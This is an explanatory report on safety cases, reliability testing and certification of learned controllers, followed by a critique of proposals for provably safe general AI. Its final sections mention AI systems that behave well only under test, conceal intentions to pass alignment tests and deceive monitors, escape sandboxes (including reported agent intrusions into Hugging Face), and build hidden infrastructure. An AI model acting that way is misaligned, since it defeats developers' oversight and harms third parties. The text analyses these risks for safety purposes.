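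## What must a safety case show before a learned controller is deployed?

The proofs about control loops depend on limits that nobody has proved, such as the maximum wind strength or error in a camera reading. In a safety case, the developer states these limits, justifies them, and explains why the system is acceptably safe if they hold.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence supports the claim, and can be a proof, a test report or a set of measurements. An argument explains why that evidence is enough. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making claims explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The claim "the car is safe" is too vague to support or refute. A better claim is "on dry motorways in daylight, the car leaves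 its lane less than once in ten million hours", because it specifies the conditions, the failure and a rate that measurements could contradict.

### A safety case for a lane controller

Take the one-dimensional lane controller again, but with an imperfect sensor. The car is x metres from the middle of its lane, the sensor reports x + d, and a disturbance w moves the car at each step. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's output is within 0.2 of −(x + d) for every reading up to 1.1 metres either way. If e is the network's error, the next position is

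x' = x + 0.1(−x − d + e) + w = 0.9x − 0.1d + 0.1e + w.

If |x| is at most 1, |d| at most 0.1, |e| at most 0.2 and |w| at most 0.07, then |x'| is at most 0.9 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 1. The car therefore never gets more than a metre from the middle. The claim that the controller is safe on a given set of roads needs at least these sub-claims:

| | Sub-claim | Evidence | Can a proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
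| 1 | The network's error is at most 0.2 for every reading up to 1.1 m | Verifier's certificate, covering rounding | Yes |
| 2 | If 1 and 3–6 hold, the car stays within 1 m of the middle | Formal proof | Yes |
| 3 | The car runs the network that the developer verified | Build records, verified compiler | Partly |
| 4 | The sensor error is at most 0.1 m | Calibration, road tests | No |
| 5 | Wind and road surface move the car at most 0.07 m per step | Measurements on the roads | No |
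| 6 | The car responds to steering as the formula assumes | Test-track data | No |
| 7 | People use the controller only on the roads and in the weather it was designed for | Operating rules, monitoring | No |
| 8 | Staying within 1 m of the middle avoids every hazard the controller could cause | Hazard analysis, incident reports | No |

Sub-claim 8 is false for many ordinary roads, because a car 1.8 metres wide that is a metre off centre in a 3.5-metre lane is 15 centimetres over the line. The developer must either prove a tighter bound or restrict the controller to lanes at least 3.8 metres wide. Even then, some hazards (situations that could lead to harm) remain, since a car in the exact middle of its lane can hit a lorry that has stopped there.

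The sub-claims that a proof cannot settle also limit the failure rate that the developer can claim. Suppose the sensor error exceeds its assumed limit once in 100,000 hours and the disturbance exceeds its assumed limit once in a million hours. Adding these rates gives an upper limit of 1.1 failures per 100,000 hours, even if the failures are related. The developer could lower this figure by using a better sensor, but not by improving the proof.

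The developer has to keep collecting some evidence after deployment. Lane markings wear away, for example, so a sensor that met its limit in the first year may not meet it in the third. The developer can regularly compare the sensor with a second one and withdraw the controller from roads where the two disagree too often.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

A common target for a critical system on an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is not extravagant. If a system just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

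To estimate how long a test would have to run to support this target, suppose the system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour.

1. If the controller acts K times an hour and each action fails with probability p = λ/K, the chance of no failure in t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−λt).
2. If λ is 10⁻⁹ or more, that chance is at most e^(−t/10⁹).
3. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system this bad would pass it at most 5% of the time. So we need e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05.
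4. This gives t = −ln(0.05) × 10⁹, or about 3 × 10⁹ hours.

That is about 342,000 years for one vehicle, or 342 years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. If a failure occurs, the test has to be longer. If the developer then retrains the network, the test must start over, because the earlier hours were run on a different controller.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the same model for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system that exactly met this target would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average. For a controller that acts ten times a second, the target works out to a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per action.

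Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Simulation can provide billions of test hours, since computers can simulate thousands of cars at once, but the result applies only to the simulator's wind, roads and sensors. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, the events that matter are so rare that the simulator's designers may never have seen one.

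### How far prior evidence and proofs can shorten the test

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge should give the system an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. With prior evidence, the chance of no failure in the next t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe that evidence. If a is 1, the evidence counts as b extra hours of failure-free running. Suppose the observer wants an even chance of another 10⁹ hours but can test for only 1,000. The prior evidence then has to be worth 999,999,000 hours, and the test adds almost nothing.

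A company's record is rarely such strong evidence. By the same kind of calculation, if a company's last ten products all met their reliability targets, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a company's first neural network.

A proof can be worth more because it supports the claim that a certain failure cannot happen at all. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the proof may contain a mistake and that it describes only a model of the system and its environment. If the proof is wrong, the failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

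Even so, a proof can shorten the test considerably. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that the proof is correct and that all its assumptions hold, in which case the system never fails. If they are wrong, it fails at some unknown rate λ. The chance that such a system survives t₀ hours and then fails in the next hour is about λe^(−λt₀), which is largest when λ = 1/t₀. So after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about 0.01/(2.718 × t₀). About 3.7 million hours bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹, and a thousand cars driving around the clock could complete them in about five months. The observer with no prior knowledge would need a billion hours.

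Most of the reduction comes from the 99%, which is hard to justify because it has to cover the wind limit, the sensor and the operating conditions as well as the proof. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how such doubts limit what an expert can claim. For example, an expert may be 99% sure that an emergency brake fails at most once in 100,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the brake might fail every time, so on this information alone the chance that it fails on its next use could be as high as about 1 in 100.

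Proofs also let the developer study the assumptions separately, for example by checking the expected wind against decades of weather records and testing the sensor without the network. After retraining the network, the developer can rerun the verifier in hours or days, whereas the kilometres of testing done with the old network are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Software standards in aviation

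Aviation regulators' main standard for airborne software, DO-178C (2011), assigns software to one of five levels according to how serious its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, covering requirements, reviews, tests and records. Regulators don't ask them to measure a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The standard also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because nobody can have confidence in their results, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

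Some of these objectives mean little for a neural network. Level A, for example, requires tests that exercise every part of the code in specified ways. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that one test can achieve complete coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Developers also cannot trace an individual weight to a written requirement.

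DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs to meet some objectives, provided they show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions. Collins Aerospace, a large avionics supplier, said in a 2019 presentation that formal methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing. Proofs about source code, for example, don't show that the program works on the aircraft's processor.

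DO-330 covers tool qualification, which is needed when a developer uses a tool to replace or automate a required activity and does not check its output. To qualify a tool, the developer specifies what it must do and provides evidence that it does so. The requirements are strictest for tools that could put an error into the software, such as code generators, and less strict for those that could only miss one, such as verifiers.

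Under this rule, a checked certificate can replace qualification of the verifier, because the developer no longer relies on unchecked output. The certificate checker and any unchecked program that translates the network or the property for it then need qualification. This is still worthwhile if the checker is much smaller than the verifier and rarely changes. In 2017 Lucas Wagner and colleagues tried both approaches with Kind 2, a program that verifies designs for control software. They prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself and also had it produce certificates that a separate program could check.

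The certificate has to cover everything the developer claims. Marabou's 2022 proofs left out the step that simplifies the verification query, so a developer using them would still have had to qualify that step or check it in another way. Nobody seems to have used a neural network verifier's certificates in certifying an aircraft, so it is uncertain how a regulator would respond.

### New rules for machine learning in aircraft

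The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by writing general guidance, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. EASA's central idea is "learning assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, applicants have to:

- show that their data suit the intended operating conditions
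- give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new data
- demonstrate that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour
- reassess the evidence if that computer changes

The last two requirements address the gap between the verified network and the one that runs.

EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. Its March 2024 guidance covers the first two levels. EASA said it would initially accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use. It would not accept them in components at the two highest assurance levels, which excludes any network that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

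These restrictions may loosen, but slowly. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). They set out a general framework that EASA links to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released draft guidance on level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers often train learned controllers this way.

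The FAA's best-known case is a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose this task because mistakes would do little harm. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an official document on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

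A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, that adds a development process for machine learning to the existing ones for systems and software. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026. No final version seems to have appeared yet. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

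Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about the standard because it focuses on how people develop a network rather than on the network they deploy. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A verifier can supply this sensitivity evidence, so a checked certificate may fit the FAA's approach better than a process standard. But the FAA also wants statistical estimates of the model's error, which a verifier cannot provide.

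Another proposal drops most of the process rules. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to a machine-learning system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. The developer argues that the specification captures what people want, that the implementation meets it, and that any additional behaviour is harmless. This approach is close to a safety case, and it gives the specification as much weight as the proof that the system meets it.

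### Standards for road vehicles

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a fully automated vehicle. The case must address topics including pedestrians, sensor faults, maintenance and the vehicle's behaviour after a crash. The standard also calls for developers to monitor whether their assumptions hold in use. It does not set a required level of safety or prescribe methods, so both a proof and a good argument from tests are acceptable evidence.

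ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, including driver assistance, requires an argument that the AI component meets its safety requirements. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. Many neural network failures are of the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

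AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for the argument and a list of the evidence it needs. In the verification stage, developers can use tests, formal verification or both. For the lane controller, developers using AMLAS would start from the safety of the whole car and explain why a network error of 0.2 is small enough. They would then have to use the verifier to show that the network meets this limit.

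### The ForMuLA study

In April 2023 EASA and Collins published ForMuLA, a study of how formal methods could support learning assurance. According to EASA, they tried the methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Ground maintenance staff use the estimate, so the network does not control anything in flight. The study found that formal methods could help assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended.

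A benchmark that Collins contributed to the 2022 VNN-COMP competition, for the same kind of network, gives an idea of the properties involved. One is that a small change in the measurements changes the estimate only slightly. Another is that a stronger sign of damage never leads to a longer estimate. A safety case would use them like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Small measurement errors don't change the estimate much | Neural network verifier |
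| Signs of more damage never lengthen the estimate | Neural network verifier |
| The estimates are close to the actual remaining life | Tests on bearings run until they fail |
| The data cover the ways in which bearings wear out in service | Statistical analysis, expert review |
| Staff replace a bearing in time if the estimate is short | Maintenance procedures |

The properties in the first two rows are useful but weak, since a network that always answered "500 hours" would have both. Only the property in the third row shows whether the estimates are good, and no verifier can establish it because the formal model does not include a real bearing.

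EASA concluded that the tools need further development before they scale to larger networks. According to a presentation by Collins Aerospace (2023), one of the project's goals was to position the company as a technology leader, so Collins had a commercial interest in a favourable outcome. The study still matters because a regulator took part and agreed that formal methods could help to meet specific objectives in its own guidance. Another EASA project, MLEAP, took up the results, and EASA says that one of MLEAP's test cases was ACAS Xu.

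### Has a regulator certified a learned controller?

No regulator seems to have certified a neural network to control a passenger aircraft. In 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described AI in commercial aviation as decision support. Neural networks have flown an experimental US fighter, the X-62A, but with safety pilots on board who could take over.

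The closest candidates advise or warn pilots rather than control the aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. There has been no clear public confirmation that it was. The FAA's agreement with Collins settles which evidence the company must provide for its altitude adviser.

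Manufacturers have put cars with neural networks on public roads without having to supply a proof about the networks. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and states such as California issue permits for automated driving. In December 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which can drive in slow motorway traffic. It approved the system as a whole, under a UN regulation that relies on tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work.

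### When safety cases fail

A long safety case can still be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The aircraft had had a safety case since 2005, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared with the Ministry of Defence and the company QinetiQ.

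Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and did not identify the danger. People had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The safety case listed fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet had dozens a year. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended shorter safety cases, written with the people who operate the aircraft and in language they can understand.

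The 30-year record was also statistically weak evidence. The pipe had been a fire risk for decades, and a system can go a long time without a catastrophe even if its failure rate is far above any acceptable target.

A safety case can also omit a hazard because nobody thought of it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The human operator was looking at a phone,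 which the Board named as the probable cause. It also named Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

A proof that the car always brakes for an object on a predicted collision course would not have saved her. The theorem could have been true throughout, because the software did not predict a collision until it was too late to avoid one. Finding the flaw required asking what happens when a person crosses where the designers expect nobody. Hazard analysis, incident reports from other companies and trials with unusual road users can all prompt that question.

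### Should the argument itself be formal?

If the proof about the controller is machine-checked, the rest of the safety case could be too. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed something close to this since 2020 under the name Assurance 2.0. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the sub-claims together imply the claim above them. Any remaining uncertainty then lies in the evidence and the assumptions, where reviewers can see it. Authors must also record possible objections, called defeaters, and either answer them or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Software can check whether the steps follow and whether any objections remain open.

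Such a check could catch incompatible assumptions about the lane controller. Suppose one team keeps the old wind limit of 0.08 while another allows a sensor error of 0.1. Each number is reasonable by itself, but with both, the car can reach 1.01 metres, so the argument no longer supports the claim. A reader could easily overlook this in a document of several hundred pages. A tool could also repeat the check after every change, and it would have flagged the Nimrod's open hazards.

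In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015), Patrick Graydon of NASA surveyed the proposals for formal safety arguments and found little evidence that formalisation improves the arguments or is worth its cost. Many mistakes in real safety arguments, such as relying on irrelevant evidence or leaving out a hazard, are not errors of logic, so a program that checks deductions will not detect them. Formal notation may also exclude pilots, maintenance staff and others who could have spotted such mistakes.

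Graydon is also skeptical of attempts to calculate a single level of confidence for a whole safety case. In 2017 he and Michael Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods and found examples in which the methods gave implausible results.

The Nimrod case supports Graydon on the most important point. The false rating for fuel leaks could have been a premise in a valid argument, and it took someone who knew the maintenance records to see that it was wrong. Assurance 2.0 partly answers this by encouraging people to look for objections such as "the fleet's records show frequent leaks". But looking for objections doesn't require formal logic, and an ordinary safety case can include them.

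The argument for formalising the parts with numbers and explicit conditions, such as the limits in the lane example, is fairly strong, because checking them takes little effort and the errors are easy to miss. It is much weaker for claims such as "the hazard list is complete", where writing the claim in logic adds no evidence. Graydon called for experiments to settle the question. Researchers could give engineers ordinary and formal versions of the same safety case, put a wrong wind limit in both, leave a hazard out of both, and count how many engineers find each error.

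## Could proofs certify much more general AI systems?

The learned controllers that people have proved safe each do one job, such as steering or braking, and engineers can define failure in a line or two. A general AI system, such as a language model that writes software, gives advice and operates computers, can fail in far more ways. Some researchers still want proofs for such systems because they expect AI to become more capable than the people who test it, and a capable system might behave well only during tests.

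### Running only what carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI should run only as software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. This is proof-carrying code on a much larger scale. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. No AI, however intelligent, can get a false theorem past a sound checker, so people can use a small trusted program to check the work of an untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that has only 300 lines of Python. The argument requires the checker to be sound, and the Collatz "disproof" showed that a proof can exploit an unsound one.

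They divide the work into four steps:

1. AI discovers the knowledge and algorithms that a task needs.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI writes a program to meet the specification.
4. AI proves that the program meets it.

The finished program would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network. Networks are good at learning because small changes to their weights can improve them gradually. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that once a network has learned something, ordinary code could do the same job just as efficiently. Another AI would therefore work out the trained network's algorithm and rewrite it as code. Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and his team used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those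 in the training data. Addition has a short algorithm, but nobody knows whether the same is true of most of what a language model has learned.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that will not operate without a proof of safety. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require such a proof, so the plan could fail at any of these points.

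They argue that only proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct in principle for an exact model of the computer, because one could prove any true property by checking every state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and a true property may have no proof short enough to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

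### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches. They also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Every approach in the family has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
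- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The proof about one car following another is a small example. The equations of motion are the world model, the specification is that the cars never touch, and a neural network verifier and a proof assistant together serve as the verifier. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate sequences to disease, and the specification would limit the risk from each order.

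Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of their levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
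| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

The highest level for the world model, level 5, uses no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. For strong guarantees, the verifier must reach at least level 8, where the search also shows how much it has covered after a limited time. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. A level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator is no more reliable than the simulator.

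Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but 37% for a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Like the wind limit for the lane controller, ε has to come from observation.

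### People, biology and harm

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build adequate models of the most serious threats. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations, in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that working out the missing microbiology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

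A reply to Dickson on the AI Alignment Forum objects that supporters have also made much narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and their close variants, without simulating a body. This seems feasible, but it would not stop a new virus that resembles nothing on the list.

Supporters also say that a numerical limit on the risk would be enough. In his talk, Tegmark proposes banning general AI that has no quantitative safety bound, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without one. But drug companies get their bounds from trials on patients, so this comparison supports requiring evidence, not necessarily proofs. Dickson considers an estimate that a machine will make a pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. A limit of one in a billion would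 be valuable, but only if the data behind the world model could support it.

People are as hard to model as viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. They suggest specifying a set of things that each person might do and proving safety for all of them, so that the proof doesn't have to predict what anyone will do. Engineers can similarly check a collision-avoidance system against a pilot's worst permitted response. But if the set includes every possible use of a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer can be proved harmless.

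They also argue that an AI could only carry out a complicated plan against humanity if the world were predictable enough for people to build good world models too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI would need only one plan that works and could adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

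Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to define harm. Researchers have proposed formal definitions, but people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but an AI that tries to minimise complaints might make it harder to complain. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of his argument is that a simplified form of the verification problem is NP-complete. That isn't decisive by itself, because verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, and tools still solve many cases.

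The difficulty arises even when only software is involved. In the discussion of Dickson's post on LessWrong, a commenter asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. One can prove that a program behaves as its author wants by analysing only that program, but proving that it damages nothing else requires knowing every way in which other systems can fail.

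Omohundro replied that his focus is on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He wants software, cryptography and hardware to be designed from the start to be verifiable. Another commenter answered that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge".

### Large networks and physical machines

Neural network verifiers cannot yet handle large language models. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by replacing the network with ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow a verifier to check each output before it takes effect, which can work even if nobody understands the AI that produced it. This suits an AI that delivers a finished program or design, but is much less suitable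 for an agent on the open internet, because the verifier would have to approve thousands of small actions, each affecting systems that nobody has modelled.

Proofs can also miss physical effects. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. In many memory chips, for example, rapidly rereading one row of cells can change bits in a neighbouring row. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys.

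Dickson asks how buyers would know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Checking this might require taking the machine apart, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer it runs on at all. Some secure chips can issue a signed record of which program they are running. This helps, but users then have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

His example of a realistic benefit is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

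### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up a programme on these ideas under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Its plans included building a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and funding a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities needed to use them.

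In a November 2025 interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting that team. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. ARIA put more effort into the shared tools instead. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, according to the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says the programme is now moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

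ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets include systems that contain AI agents, as well as code that runs on millions of Android devices. These projects resemble the verification of seL4 more than a proof that a general AI is safe.

ARIA has also supported Komendantskaya's work on systems that include a neural network. Like Teuber and colleagues, she combines a proof that the network has a certain property with a proof that the whole system is safe if it does. She adds a proof that the property keeps its meaning when the system converts quantities in real units, such as metres, into the network's inputs and converts the network's outputs back.

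AI systems can already write verified software, including the compression program lean-zip. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* summarised several benchmarks in late 2025. In one, language models had to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove that each program met its specification. They succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny. In another, the models received only an informal description and had to write the specification too, and even leading models succeeded less than 4% of the time. The two benchmarks use different problems, so the missing specification may not explain the whole gap. Newer models have long overtaken the ones tested, and the figures are rough because the newsletter's author had a language model rewrite the summaries and did not check them.

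The newsletter had just dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its name. Its writer found the idea too much like science fiction and thought the word "guarantee" didn't convey several imperfect layers of protection.

### Safety cases for general models

OpenAI also relies on layers of protection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for the most capable general models "nascent". On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

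The guidelines cover training but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that cheat
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested
- use models from the training run to search for ways out of the sandbox
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
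- monitor agents live and pause a run automatically if they misbehave

None of these is a formal proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases into its own process. It trains frontier models without live internet access and combines sandboxes and monitoring with evidence that a model is aligned, meaning it reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI says it learned not to rely on sandboxes alone when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

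Like separate proof checkers, such layers protect much less if they tend to fail together. For example, a model that hides its intentions could both pass the alignment tests and deceive the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related objection that a system might recognise a test and behave differently in use. Tracking whether models recognise tests is a sensible response, but the tracking is itself a test that a model might evade.

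Proofs could strengthen the sandbox. OpenAI isolates its models in virtual machines, which are kept apart by a program called a hypervisor. According to the newsletter, the company BlueRock has published the specification and proofs for a hypervisor called NOVA. Proving that one virtual machine cannot write to another's memory doesn't require a model of people, viruses or other companies' servers. But such a proof would not stop an agent from misusing a permitted connection or deceiving an employee.

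### What better provers change

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann Hypothesis suggest that these experts were, if anything, too cautious. Omohundro also expected this ability to "open the floodgates" for safety applications, but that has not happened so far.

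Better provers mainly help with the last two of Tegmark and Omohundro's four steps, writing the program and proving it correct. If proofs come to take much less effort, developers can verify software that was never worth verifying before, and repeat the proof after every change. Better provers help less with large neural networks, because some proofs about them may be too long to write down however good the prover is.

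AI can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a draft or to find cases where two drafts disagree. A person still has to decide which draft is right in each case. World models also need data that a prover cannot provide, such as how toxic a molecule is or how people use a chatbot's advice. Dickson anticipated this, writing that AI would probably help with proving but that the greatest difficulties were in modelling and specification. For the DNA synthesiser, a better prover could make it much easier to show that the machine never makes a sequence on its list, but biologists would still have to find out which sequences belong on the list.
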